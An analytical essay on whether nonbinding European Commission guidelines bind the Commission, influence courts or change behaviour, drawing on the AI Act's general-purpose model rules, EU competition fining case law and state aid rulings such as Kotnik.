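# Do nonbinding European Commission guidelines steer frontier AI developers?

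## What are nonbinding guidelines, and which apply to AI developers?

The European Commission is the executive body of the European Union (EU). It proposes EU laws, which the European Parliament and the Council of national ministers then adopt, and in some fields it enforces them through its own investigations and fines. The Commission also issues many guidelines, notices and communications, and endorses codes of practice. Lawyers call these official texts soft law because they state rules without being legally binding. Since July 2025 the Commission has used soft law for companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which develop general-purpose AI models. These models can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and companies can build them into many different products.

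Article 288 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (consolidated text, European Union, 2012) lists the legal forms that EU institutions use. A regulation is binding in full and applies directly in every member state. A directive obliges the member states it addresses to reach a result but lets them choose how. A decision, which is the form the Commission uses to fine a company, is also binding in full, but if it names addressees, it binds only them. Recommendations and opinions have no binding force. Guidelines are not on the list; they are among the instruments that grew out of the institutions' practice, which Riesenhuber calls atypical in *Legal Instruments of the EU (Others)*. Riesenhuber adds that lawyers classify an EU act by its content, whatever its title, so calling a text "guidelines" does not settle whether it binds anyone.

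The European Commission writes guidelines because laws are general, and those who must comply want to know how the enforcer interprets them. For example, the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, defines a general-purpose AI model partly by its "significant generality", which gives little help to a company with a borderline model. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) (the AI Guidelines) acknowledge that the definition contains no specific criteria for developers to check, and supply one based on the amount of computing used in training.

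Guidelines are also quick to produce. The Commission opened a public consultation on the AI Guidelines on 22 April 2025 and published the final text on 18 July, less than three months later. Amending the AI Act took about eight months, which was fast for EU legislation. The Commission proposed the amendment in November 2025, and the Parliament and the Council signed the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) on 8 July 2026. The Commission can withdraw or rewrite its guidelines without a vote in the Parliament or the Council. However, it cannot use guidelines to create new duties, and its reading of the law is never final, because only the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, can interpret EU law authoritatively.

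### Competition law and state aid law

Two older fields have the longest record of how such texts work in practice. EU competition law forbids agreements between companies that restrict competition, unless the agreement brings benefits that meet conditions in the Treaty. It also forbids dominant companies from abusing their position. Until May 2004, a company could notify an agreement to the Commission and ask for an exemption, which only the Commission could grant. Regulation 1/2003 abolished that procedure. Companies must now judge for themselves whether their agreements are lawful, and the Commission shares enforcement with national competition authorities and courts. For example, a manufacturer that wants to restrict where its distributors may sell can no longer get advance clearance. Its lawyers instead read the Commission's guidelines on distribution agreements and hope that a national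 court would interpret the law the same way.

State aid law regulates governments and other public authorities when they give selected companies an advantage, such as a grant, a tax break or a cheap loan, that threatens to distort competition. A government that plans to give such aid must notify the Commission and wait for approval before paying it, except for small amounts and standard categories that EU regulations exempt. The Commission alone decides whether aid is compatible with the single market, subject to review by the EU courts. National courts can order a company to repay aid that a government paid without notifying the Commission, but they cannot declare the aid compatible. The Commission has wide discretion in deciding compatibility, and it publishes guidelines on what it expects to approve in areas such as regional aid and the rescue of failing firms.

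The AI Act combines features of both arrangements. As in state aid law, the Commission is the only enforcer of the rules for general-purpose AI models, so no national authority can fine a developer for breaking them. It acts through the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these developers. But developers do not need permission in advance, as governments do when they grant state aid. They assess their own compliance, release the model and answer for it afterwards, much as companies do under competition law. They must notify the Commission of their most capable models within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross the threshold, but this is not a request for approval.

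This difference limits what the older record can show about AI. A government has a strong reason to follow state aid guidelines when the Commission can hold up the aid, but AI developers face no such delay. National courts' experience in competition cases is also an imperfect guide, since those courts have no role in the Commission's enforcement against AI developers.

### The AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models

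The AI Act is a regulation, so its rules bind developers directly. They apply to the "provider", meaning whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether free or for payment. The rules apply wherever the provider is based. A provider outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it before placing a model on the market, unless an exemption for open-source models applies. Offering a model through a programming interface, a download or a chatbot counts as placing it on the market. In the AI Guidelines, the European Commission also counts some internal uses, where a company needs the model to provide a service to others or where the use affects the rights of people in the EU. In the Commission's view, a company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider only if the change is significant.

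Every provider has four duties under Article 53, which the European Commission's *Article 53* reproduces with the amendments of July 2026. It must keep technical documentation of the model, including its training and testing, and give this to the authorities on request. It must give companies that build the model into their own products enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to identify and respect rightsholders' opt-outs from text and data mining. It must also publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content it used for training. Providers of open-source models that meet certain conditions are exempt from the two documentation duties, but they still need the copyright policy and the public summary.

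Providers of models with systemic risk have additional obligations, and the open-source exemption does not apply to them. Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. The Act presumes this risk when training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Article 55 requires these providers to evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke unwanted behavior. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. Article 55 does not specify how much testing is enough or what counts as a good risk assessment.

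These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, when its powers to demand information, evaluate models, order a provider to withdraw a model and impose fines began. The first formal requests for information were made on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The amending regulation of July 2026 postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, but did not change the three 2 August dates.

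How much the 2027 deadline covers depends on what counts as one model. In the AI Guidelines, the European Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after its large initial training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. On that reading, a provider that released a model in early 2025 and updated it in 2026 still has until August 2027 to bring the updated model into compliance. The deadline is binding law, but this way of counting models is the Commission's interpretation, so a developer that relies on the later date for an updated model is relying on soft law.

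### The texts that accompany the Act

Four kinds of text fill in the detail, and their legal weight differs.

| Text | Question it answers | Date | Formal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Guidelines | Who has duties under the Act, and when? | 18 July 2025 | Nonbinding interpretation by the Commission |
| General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) | How can a provider meet its duties? | 10 July 2025 | Voluntary; signatories may rely on it to demonstrate compliance |
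| Template for the training-data summary | What belongs in the public summary? | 24 July 2025 | The Act obliges providers to follow it |
| Harmonised standards | How can a provider meet its duties, in technical terms? | Still to come | Voluntary; compliance brings a presumption of conformity |

In paragraph 9 of the AI Guidelines, the European Commission wrote that "[t]hese guidelines are not binding for providers of general-purpose AI models". The same paragraph explains that they set out the Commission's interpretation of the Act, "on which it will base its enforcement action", and that the Commission would still have to assess each case individually. Nonbinding status therefore offers a developer little reassurance. It is free to disagree with the Commission, but the Commission is also the authority that will investigate it, and the disagreement would end in court. Paragraph 9 also mentions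 only providers, which leaves open whether the guidelines bind the Commission itself. The Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a summary published the same day, uses the broader phrase "not legally binding".

Independent experts wrote the Code and delivered it to the Commission. The Commission and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, a body of member-state representatives, then assessed it as adequate. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers, and its chapter on safety and security is for those whose models carry systemic risk. Providers can become signatories to the whole Code or to some chapters. Those that do not sign have to show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of complying.

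Under the original Act, the Commission could have approved a code by implementing act, a binding measure that would have given the code general validity across the EU. The July 2026 regulation removed that power. In the regulation's recitals, which explain the law, the EU gives as one reason that such codes have "limited legal effect" and grant no presumption of conformity. Under a presumption of conformity, the law treats anyone who meets a recognised standard as compliant until someone shows otherwise. Signing the Code makes compliance easier to demonstrate, but the Commission can still find that a signatory has broken the Act. The AI Guidelines still mention the route to general validity, so they are out of date on this point.

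Harmonised standards are technical standards that European standardisation organisations develop at the Commission's request. Following them would give developers a presumption of conformity with the Act, which following the Code does not. The Act treats the Code as a stopgap until these standards exist. If they come late or prove unsatisfactory, the Commission may adopt common specifications, which are binding in form.

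The template differs from the other guidance because Article 53 requires providers to write their training-data summaries "according to a template provided by the AI Office", so a provider that ignores it risks breaching the Act. Like the other guidance, it is a document from the AI Office with explanations attached. Whether developers use the template is therefore weak evidence about soft law, but it is a useful comparison. If developers followed the voluntary Code more closely than the compulsory template, legal force could not be their main reason for complying.

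Guidance on how to interpret the Code has also begun to appear. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) covers a single commitment in the Code, which concerns who inside a company is responsible for overseeing, owning, monitoring and checking systemic risk. The report analyses the commitment's ordinary meaning, context and purpose, as lawyers would analyse a statute, and turns the result into a checklist. The Act gives the checklist no legal force, but the report suggests that people in and around the Commission expect companies to read the Code closely enough to argue about its wording.

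### Three meanings of "steer"

Nonbinding guidelines may oblige the Commission to follow what it wrote, change how judges interpret the law, or change how companies behave. Any of these effects can occur without the others. For example, a court could hold the Commission to its guidelines even if no company reads them, and companies might follow guidelines that a court would reject.

Case law is the main source of evidence on whether the Commission must follow its own guidelines. The best evidence is a judgment in which an EU court annuls or corrects a Commission decision because the Commission departed from its guidelines without good reason. Everyday decisions that match the guidelines are much weaker evidence, since officials often write down what they already do and would have kept doing anyway. The informative cases are those in which the Commission wanted to depart from its guidelines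 and could not, or did so without consequence. There can be few such cases on AI yet, because the Commission could not fine a provider before August 2026.

Counting the judgments that cite a guideline is an unreliable way to measure its influence on courts, because a judge may cite a guideline without relying on it, or follow it closely without mentioning it. Guidelines also repeat a great deal of existing case law, so a judgment that agrees with them may simply agree with earlier judgments. Better evidence comes from disputes where the guidelines contained a position that no court had yet taken, or that earlier rulings contradicted, and where the judges explained why they accepted or rejected it. In those disputes, one can at least argue about what the court would have decided without the guidelines.

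Changes in company behaviour are the hardest to attribute. For AI developers, the right comparison is between the AI Act with its soft law and the AI Act alone, because a developer that began documenting its training data in August 2025 may only have been obeying Article 53. Other factors also influenced developers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published their own safety frameworks before the Code existed, and a California law passed in September 2025 requires large developers to publish such frameworks. Customers and insurers may ask for the same documents.

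Signatures are a poor measure for the same reason. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* reports that most of the relevant providers of the most advanced models have signed the Code and are implementing it. That is high uptake for a voluntary text, but the companies that sign first may be those with the least to change. Comparing signatories with non-signatories has the same problem unless it also covers what each company did before July 2025. Narrow practices are more useful evidence than general commitments to safety. The Code is a plausible cause if a developer adopts a practice only after signing, and that practice is specified in the Code but not spelled out in the Act or required by any other law. The case is stronger if the developer follows the practice only for models it offers in the EU.

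## When must the Commission follow its own competition guidelines?

The leading judgment on this question arose from a cartel among producers of district heating pipes, the insulated pipes that carry hot water from a central plant to buildings. In late 1990 the four Danish producers agreed to cooperate on their home market, and German producers joined from 1991. By 1994 a "directors' club" of company heads was setting sales quotas for the whole of Europe, while local sales managers decided who would win each project and coordinated the bids accordingly. In March 1995 the members organised a boycott of the customers and suppliers of Powerpipe, a Swedish competitor that had already complained to the Commission. After inspectors arrived in June, the cartel moved its German meetings to Zurich and continued until the following spring.

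The Commission fined ten companies in October 1998. The engineering group ABB received the largest fine, 70 million ECU (the euro's predecessor), while KE KELIT, a small Austrian company, was fined 360,000 ECU. Seven of the ten took their case to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, which ruled in *Dansk Rørindustri and Others v Commission of the European Communities* (2005).

The companies complained mainly about timing. The Commission published guidelines on calculating fines in January 1998, almost two years after the cartel ended and two months after the companies had their hearing. It then used the new method without telling them beforehand. According to the companies, the Commission had previously calculated fines as a percentage of a company's turnover in the product concerned. Under the 1998 guidelines it started from a fixed sum based on the seriousness of the infringement,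 and for the pipe cartel it chose starting points of 20, 10, 5 and 1 million ECU according to the size of the company. The companies argued that this was a heavier penalty introduced after the event, and that they were entitled to rely on the old method.

It is odd that this case became the authority on whether the Commission must follow its guidelines, because the Commission had followed them and the companies wished it had not.

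### How publishing a rule limits the Commission

The General Court (then called the Court of First Instance), the lower of the two EU courts that hear these cases, had held that only the regulation on fines was law and that the guidelines were not part of it, so the ban on retroactive penalties could not apply to them. The Court of Justice rejected that premise. Under its earlier case law on internal staff rules, an authority that makes an exception to its own rules of practice must justify it with reasons that respect equal treatment. The Court reasoned that this must hold with more force for rules that the Commission publishes for companies to read. By publishing such rules and announcing that it will apply them, the Commission limits its own discretion. If it then departs from them, a court may find that it has breached a general principle of law.

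Lawyers call this the self-binding effect. The Court named two principles that can produce it, equal treatment and legitimate expectations. Equal treatment requires an authority to treat comparable cases alike unless it can justify a difference. Once the Commission has published a method, a company can compare its treatment with that method and with how the Commission treated others. The principle of legitimate expectations protects those who reasonably relied on clear assurances from an authority.

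The Court also held that companies could challenge the legality of the guidelines themselves when the Commission applied them. It ruled that the guidelines counted as "law" under Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which forbids a heavier penalty than the one that applied at the time of the offence. A change to the guidelines could therefore be unlawful if companies could not reasonably have foreseen it.

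The companies lost on that last point. The regulation had always allowed fines of up to 10 percent of a company's total turnover, and the Court had held since 1983 that the Commission could raise fines within that limit whenever its policy required. A business with access to legal advice had to expect that the Commission might do so, through individual decisions or new guidelines. The argument from legitimate expectations failed for much the same reason, since nobody can rely on the Commission to leave the level of fines or the method of calculating them unchanged.

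By contrast, the Court of Justice accepted in the same case that companies could rely on the Commission's 1996 Leniency Notice. In that notice, the Commission had promised lower fines to cartel members that cooperated, and had written that it knew companies would rely on the notice. But the promise covered only a percentage reduction, not the amount to which the Commission would apply it. Two of the companies wanted the more generous terms of an earlier draft, but the Court answered that a draft gives no assurance. The Commission could therefore be bound by what it had promised in a published notice, but not by its past decisions or drafts.

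The judgment protects companies more against unequal treatment under the current guidelines than against the Commission adopting new ones. The Court did not have to correct a departure from the guidelines, so evidence that they constrain the Commission has to come from later cases.

### Why general principles matter

Legal scholars have built a broader account on this reasoning. For *Hybridity Before the Court*, Stefan (2012) did a quantitative analysis and a close reading of EU competition and state aid case law. Soft law appeared in more and more of the judgments, orders and opinions, and the EU courts gave it legal effects through general principles of law. Stefan's explanation of how these effects arise is more useful here than the citation counts, which are a poor measure of influence.

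According to Devine and Eliantonio's account of Stefan's later book in *EU Soft Law in the Hands of National Authorities* (2018), the EU courts treat soft law mainly as an aid to interpretation. It can bind if an institution has limited its own discretion by publishing the text, or if the text amounts to an individual decision that gives someone specific expectations.

This is why the effect is real but easy to escape. A company that invokes a guideline is relying on equal treatment or legitimate expectations, and the guideline is evidence of what the Commission undertook to do. The claim therefore fails if there is a good reason for treating the company differently, because equal treatment does not require identical treatment of cases that differ. The effect reaches the Commission in particular because the Commission made the promise. Georgieva (2015), in *Soft Law in EU Competition Law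 and its Judicial Reception*, describes the Commission as the only institution that competition soft law binds, and argues that such texts can reduce legal certainty because they raise expectations that companies cannot defend in court. That criticism applies best to disputes in which the Commission is not a party.

The rule once applied only to fines, but the Court of Justice has since applied it to state aid, in *Kotnik* (2016), and the EU courts have applied it to merger control. In a footnote to its *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026), the Commission cites the pipe judgment and acknowledges that it may depart from guidelines in individual cases only if it gives reasons compatible with equal treatment.

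### Calculating a fine

How much the rule constrains the Commission depends on how precise the guidelines are. The current Fining Guidelines, from 2006, are among the most precise it has published. According to the Commission's November 2011 factsheet *Fines for breaking EU Competition Law*, they replaced the 1998 text because the old method had produced fines that were too low for large companies, long-running cartels and repeat offenders. The new method starts from sales, which is closer to what the pipe producers had wanted.

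A hypothetical company belonged to a cartel for five years and sold 100 million euros' worth of the cartel's product in its last full year as a member. Its total turnover is 900 million euros.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Take a percentage of annual sales for gravity | 18% of €100 million | €18 million |
| Multiply by the years of infringement | €18 million × 5 | €90 million |
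| Add an "entry fee" for joining a cartel at all | 18% of €100 million | €108 million in total |
| Apply the legal maximum | 10% of €900 million | €90 million |

The Commission has some freedom in choosing the 18 percent but almost none in the multiplication. The guidelines allow anything up to 30 percent for gravity and between 15 and 25 percent for the entry fee. In practice, the Commission has used a much narrower range. *Setting Fines in Antitrust Cases* (Gentile, Reims and Petrov, 2021) reviewed decisions up to mid-2020 and found that it used 15 to 17 percent for gravity in most cartel cases. The lowest figure was 15 and the highest 25, for a cartel in marine hoses that fixed prices and rigged bids almost worldwide. In all but the first three cartel cases under the 2006 text, the Commission used the same percentage for the entry fee as for gravity. In the example, each percentage point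 therefore adds 6 million euros, so the total before the cap would be 90 million at 15 percent and 150 million at 25 percent.

The Commission can then adjust the amount. It may add up to 100 percent for each previous infringement, and has usually added 50 or 60 percent for repeat offenders. A 50 percent increase would raise the amount in the example to 162 million euros. The Commission has typically given companies with a minor role in the cartel a reduction of between 5 and 20 percent. For very large companies, it often multiplies the fine by 1.1 or 1.2 so that it is large enough to matter to them. It also has some discretion over which sales count, for instance when the last full year was untypical.

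None of the possible increases would raise this company's fine, because even the lowest percentage that the Commission had used for a cartel would produce exactly 90 million euros, which is the company's cap of 10 percent of turnover. Regulation 1/2003, which is binding law, sets this cap. By mid-2020 the cap had reduced the fines of 40 companies. A company with a turnover of 2 billion euros would have a cap of 200 million, and the choice between 15 and 25 percent could change its fine by 60 million. The Commission applies any leniency reduction after the cap, so the first company would pay 63 million euros if it had earned a 30 percent discount by cooperating.

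Some departures from the guidelines cause no dispute. Gentile and colleagues describe the 2006 text as rounding part-years up, so four months count as half a year and eight months as a full year. The European Commission instead described a calculation in years and months in its 2011 factsheet. Counting months generally lowers the fine, so companies have little reason to object.

### Departing with reasons

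Point 37 of the Fining Guidelines also lets the Commission depart from the usual method when the particular features of a case, or the need to deter, require it. Covington's *The EU Commission's cartel fining challenges* (2019) describes a case that did not fit the method, in which a group of recyclers colluded to pay less for scrap car batteries. Because the cartel concerned purchases rather than sales, the Commission based the fine on the value of the purchases. But the cartel had pushed that value down, so a fine based on it alone would have rewarded the companies for their success. The Commission therefore added 10 percent.

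The Commission handled the broker ICAP less carefully. ICAP had helped banks run a cartel in derivatives linked to yen interest rates, but it did not trade in that market itself, so it had no sales there to count. The Commission considered ICAP's brokerage fees a poor measure of its part in the infringement and departed from the usual method. The General Court annulled the fine, and the Court of Justice upheld the annulment. Covington explains that the Commission's reasoning was inadequate because the decision contained no method that anyone could follow. The fine might well have survived if the decision had explained the alternative method.

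The envelope maker Printeos won in a similar way. In December 2014 it settled a price-fixing case with the Commission. Most of the companies involved did nearly all their business in envelopes, so the 10 percent cap would have evened out the differences between their fines. Before applying the cap, the Commission used point 37 to reduce the amounts by different percentages. According to Lexgo's *Envelope maker's cartel fine annulled in first successful European settlement appeal*, Printeos complained that it could not tell why another company had received a larger reduction, and so could not check whether the Commission had treated them equally. The General Court agreed. Norton Rose Fulbright's *General Court judgment on European Commission’s settlement procedure* reports that the court called the duty to explain a fine "even more fundamental" when the Commission departs from its guidelines.

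Printeos won in the General Court in December 2016, but on 16 June 2017 the Commission again imposed a fine of 4.7 million euros on the company, as Van Bael & Bellis' *European Commission re-adopts decision against manufacturer in envelope cartel case* (2017) reports. Critics could fairly conclude that the self-binding effect is empty. If the Commission can depart from its guidelines whenever it gives reasons, and can supply missing reasons after losing in court, the rule only requires it to explain its decisions better.

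Much of this objection is right for companies that mainly care about the size of the fine. The duty to give reasons still constrains the Commission somewhat, because it has to justify a departure to several companies that will compare their fines, and the next company can quote its explanation. The EU courts can also recalculate a fine themselves instead of sending it back. But a court will rarely find that no reason could justify a departure, and otherwise the Commission can usually reach the result it wanted by explaining it properly.

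### How often companies have won

The record up to mid-2020 is consistent with this. Gentile and colleagues reviewed each element of the Fining Guidelines and noted which challenges had succeeded in court. They found no successful challenges to the gravity percentage, the entry fee or the increase for deterrence, where the guidelines either set a range or leave the Commission broad discretion.

Companies won more often when they disputed the duration of an infringement, usually because the Commission had not proved that they took part throughout. They could have won that argument even if no guidelines existed. Three challenges to increases for repeat offending also succeeded. In one, the General Court cut the increase for the Italian group Eni from 60 to 50 percent because Bayer, which also had one earlier infringement, had received 50. As the theory predicts, the court applied equal treatment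 by comparing Eni with another company.

Some of the other wins depended more directly on a published text. The General Court raised a reduction for limited involvement from 10 to 20 percent in a case about bananas, and another reduction from 5 to 8 percent in a case about battery recycling. The guidelines list encouragement by public authorities as a mitigating factor, and the court gave a French pharmacists' association a small reduction because the Commission had overlooked an official circular that influenced the association's conduct. Under the Leniency Notice, the court raised one chemical company's discount from 35 to 43.5 percent. In another case it held that the Commission had to apply partial immunity after the 10 percent cap, because applying it earlier could make it worthless. Companies that provide evidence have something definite to enforce because the notice contains a fairly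 specific promise.

The Commission can reduce a fine for a reason that its guidelines do not list as a mitigating factor, but it is harder for a company to insist on such a reduction. The Commission once cut fines by 60 percent because of unusual regulation in the banana trade, a factor not on the list. When the metals company Ecka asked for a reduction because it had not disputed the facts, the General Court refused, partly because that factor was not on the list either.

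None of this shows how often such challenges succeed. Gentile and colleagues recorded which arguments worked, but not how many companies had tried each one. The European Commission stated in 2011 that the courts had upheld over 90 percent of its fines by value, but that figure covers every ground of appeal, and a few very large fines can dominate it. A low success rate could mean either that judges let the Commission ignore its guidelines or that its lawyers follow them carefully because they expect to be sued. The steady use of 15 to 17 percent suggests that the Commission is cautious, though officials who just preferred consistency would behave the same way.

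### A text about priorities

Guidance on Article 102, the ban on abuse of a dominant position, gave companies much less to enforce. The Commission presented it in December 2008 and formally adopted it in February 2009. In it, the Commission set out its enforcement priorities, the kinds of case it intended to pursue, and stated that the guidance was not a statement of the law. A company whose conduct fell outside the priorities could hope that the Commission would leave it alone, but the conduct might still be illegal, and a competitor could sue over it in a national court.

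In the guidance, the Commission favoured judging a company's conduct by its effects. For low prices and rebates, its main tool was the as-efficient-competitor test, a check on whether a rival with the same costs as the dominant company could match that company's prices without making a loss. If so, the Commission would normally see less reason to intervene.

The litigation over Intel's rebates shows how little such guidance binds the Commission. Intel had given computer makers rebates on condition that they bought all or nearly all of their processors of a certain type from Intel. In May 2009, three months after adopting the guidance, the Commission fined Intel 1.06 billion euros. It said the guidance did not apply to proceedings that had begun earlier, but that its decision was consistent with the guidance, and it included a long as-efficient-competitor analysis. In 2014 the General Court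 agreed that the guidance did not apply. It upheld the fine without reviewing the analysis, because it considered rebates of this kind unlawful regardless of the result.

The Court of Justice set that judgment aside in 2017. It held that the General Court had to examine Intel's criticisms of how the Commission had carried out the test, because the test had played an important role in the Commission's decision. The General Court did so, found serious errors and annulled the fine in 2022. The Court of Justice upheld the annulment in October 2024. Earlier, in *Post Danmark II* (2015), the Court of Justice had described the guidance as merely the Commission's approach to choosing its cases.

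Intel won because the Commission had relied on an economic test and applied it badly, not because the court held the Commission to its guidance. The guidance may still have led the Commission to run the test, since the Commission had publicly committed itself to this kind of analysis and wanted its decision to look consistent with that commitment. But the same officials were developing the policy and the Intel case during the same years, and they might have run the test without the guidance. The case is better evidence that courts hold the Commission to the reasoning in its decisions than that they hold it to a statement of priorities.

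In March 2023, while its Intel appeal was pending, the Commission amended the guidance and gave the as-efficient-competitor test a smaller role. According to the Commission's *Application of Article 102 TFEU*, it did so in response to changes in markets and case law. Amending guidance is the simplest way for the Commission to stop being bound by it, because the Commission doesn't have to give reasons specific to any one company. The Court had already accepted such changes in the pipe case, even when applied to past conduct, as long as companies could have foreseen them.

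The Commission began a fuller replacement at the same time. It published a draft of the first proper guidelines on excluding competitors in August 2024, adopted the final text on 3 September 2026 and withdrew the old guidance. *The European Commission's Draft Guidelines on Exclusionary Abuses* (Akman, Fumagalli and Motta, 2024), a critique of the draft, welcomed its aims of giving companies more legal certainty and helping them assess their own conduct. The Commission kept those aims in the final text, which sets out how it thinks courts and authorities should identify an abuse. A company can now try to hold the Commission to an interpretation of the law, whereas the old guidance gave it only a list of priorities.

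Some of the commitments changed between the draft and the final version. The Commission retreated from the draft's suggestion that a company might be dominant with a very low market share, which Freshfields had considered one of the draft's most controversial points. According to Crowell & Moring's *European Commission publishes landmark guidelines on exclusionary abuses by dominant companies* (2026), dominance is now generally unlikely, but still possible, below a share of 40 percent. The Commission also softened its presumptions that certain practices, such as exclusive dealing, harm competition. White & Case's *European Commission softens its presumption-based approach in its final guidelines* explains that the strength of these presumptions may now vary with the type of conduct and the evidence, and that a company can rebut them. The Commission kept the draft's basic test, under which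 conduct must depart from normal competition "on the merits" and be capable of excluding competitors to be an abuse.

A company would find these terms much harder to enforce than a multiplication by five years, because the 40 percent figure has an exception and competition on the merits is almost always a matter of judgment. Abbott (2026) objects in *Competing Too Well* that the Commission still has considerable room to decide when vigorous competition becomes unlawful. Freshfields criticizes the text for giving more weight to court judgments that help the Commission intervene than to those that restrain it. If Freshfields is right, following the guidelines will not restrict the Commission much, and its duty to follow them will give dominant companies limited protection.

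In the footnote that cites the pipe judgment, the European Commission also says in advance that one possible reason for departing from the guidelines is the need to keep up with the EU courts' interpretation of Article 102. This is reasonable, because the courts' interpretation prevails over the Commission's anyway, but it makes the Commission's promise to follow the guidelines less valuable. Much of the text restates existing case law, and on those points a company can rely on the judgments themselves. The promise adds something only where the Commission has taken a position before the courts have, and a later judgment against that position would give the Commission a reason to depart from it.

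## Why do governments follow state aid guidelines that do not bind them?

Governments must wait for the Commission's approval before they pay most state aid, under a rule in Article 108(3) of the Treaty known as the standstill obligation. Only the Council can approve aid in the Commission's place, and only in exceptional circumstances. The Treaty prohibits most state aid but lets the Commission approve aid for certain purposes, such as remedying "a serious disturbance in the economy" of a member state. A finance minister cannot tell from those words whether a particular bank rescue would be approved, so the guidelines provide more detailed criteria.

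The Commission has published criteria for many kinds of aid. *Opinion of Advocate General Pikamäe delivered on 2 March 2023*, written to advise the Court of Justice, lists rules on regional aid and research, on instruments such as guarantees, on sectors such as agriculture and energy, and on aid during the Covid-19 pandemic and the war in Ukraine (Pikamäe, 2023). The self-binding effect, which Pikamäe calls "comply or explain", applies to all of them.

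Ignoring the guidelines can delay a government's aid and force the recipient to repay it. Once the Commission has a complete notification, it has two months for a first examination. If it has doubts, it opens a formal investigation, which it aims to finish within 18 months and may end by refusing the aid. If the government pays without waiting, the Commission can later order it to recover any incompatible aid from the recipient, with interest. An article on pandemic aid published by PYMNTS therefore advises companies to check that the Commission has approved the scheme that supports them. A company that needs money this year also has reason to want a plan that fits the guidelines.

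### Slovenia's banks

The Commission's Banking Communication, which applied from 1 August 2013, shows how much a government may do to meet such criteria. It set out when the Commission would approve public money for failing banks. Shareholders had to absorb losses first, followed by holders of subordinated debt, who earn higher interest because they rank behind ordinary creditors if the bank becomes insolvent. The Commission did not require depositors or ordinary bondholders to contribute.

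If the bank had fallen below its minimum legal capital, it had to write down its subordinated debt or convert it into shares before the government paid any aid. If it was still above the minimum, it had to try to raise capital by other means first. The Commission allowed exceptions where these steps would endanger financial stability or produce disproportionate results. It also required that no creditor end up worse off than if the state had given no aid.

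In a simplified example, a bank has lost 1 billion euros and has 400 million in share capital and 250 million in subordinated debt. The state has to cover 600 million if only the shareholders contribute, but 350 million if the subordinated creditors also lose everything.

This was a change of policy. Early in the financial crisis, the Commission had applied the same Treaty provision without requiring creditors to contribute. In September 2013, Slovenia's central bank found that five Slovenian banks did not have enough assets to repay their creditors and depositors. Slovenia's banking law let the central bank write off shares and subordinated debt or convert the debt into shares. On 17 December, it used these powers to recapitalise two of the banks, rescue a third and wind up the other two. The Commission approved the aid the next day.

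Investors who had lost their money challenged the law before Slovenia's Constitutional Court, as did the National Council and the national ombudsman. The Constitutional Court saw this as a challenge to the Banking Communication itself, because the Slovenian provisions were meant to transpose it into national law. Governments transpose directives, which they are legally obliged to carry out, so the Constitutional Court asked the Court of Justice whether the communication was also binding on member states.

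The Court of Justice held in *Tadej Kotnik and Others v Državni zbor Republike Slovenije* (2016) that the guidelines do not bind governments. They bind only the Commission, which must as a general rule approve aid that meets their criteria. A government may still notify aid that does not meet them, and the Commission must then examine any exceptional circumstances the government raises and give reasons if it refuses. Meeting the criteria is therefore normally enough for approval, but not required. The Court added that a government that spares subordinated creditors risks the Commission declaring the aid incompatible.

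The creditors lost on almost every point. They could not claim legitimate expectations, because nobody had promised that the Commission would approve the aid or that their investments would be safe. Their property rights argument failed partly because the communication did not oblige Slovenia to do anything, and partly because they should lose no more than they would in an insolvency. The Court did hold that write-downs must not go beyond what is needed to cover a bank's capital shortfall. According to Mondaq's *Court of Justice of the European Union confirms validity*, the competition commissioner, Margrethe Vestager, said the judgment would not affect pending talks with governments about aid to their banks.

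Slovenia is strong evidence that the Commission steered a government. The practice was specific and recent, and the court that heard the challenge traced the law to the communication. It is harder to tell how much the communication contributed beyond the Commission's power to refuse aid. The Commission could have demanded the same losses in a decision on each bank, without publishing a communication. But publishing it let Slovenia know in advance what losses the Commission would require and prepare the legal powers to impose them. Approval within a day would have been much less likely if the two sides had still been negotiating who should bear the losses.

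### How free is a government to propose something else?

In a case brought by makers of fertilisers and man-made fibres, the Court repeated that governments are free to notify other kinds of aid. Power companies pass on the cost of EU emission allowances in their electricity prices, and an EU directive encourages governments to compensate industries that might otherwise move production abroad. In September 2020 the Commission published guidelines that limited this compensation to 14 sectors until the end of 2030. It dropped fertilisers, which had been on the previous list.

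The companies asked the EU courts to annul the list. To bring the case, they had to show that the list directly affected their legal position. The General Court held that it did not, because any government could still notify the Commission of aid for fertiliser makers and argue that they qualified under the Treaty. The court acknowledged that the Commission would very probably refuse. In its *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber) of 13 July 2023*, the Court of Justice agreed that the companies could not sue. It accepted that the guidelines reduced their chances of receiving aid, but held that the guidelines did not by themselves determine whether the companies were eligible.

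The Court describes the law correctly, but its view is a poor guide to what a government would do. Few ministers would spend months preparing a notification they expect to fail. Energy Monitor's *New EU state aid rules keep energy transition on the back burner* likewise describes energy aid outside the guidelines as unlikely to win approval. The best evidence for the Court's view would be a Commission approval of aid that plainly failed a criterion in guidelines covering it. The Court cited no such approval in *Kotnik* or the fertiliser case.

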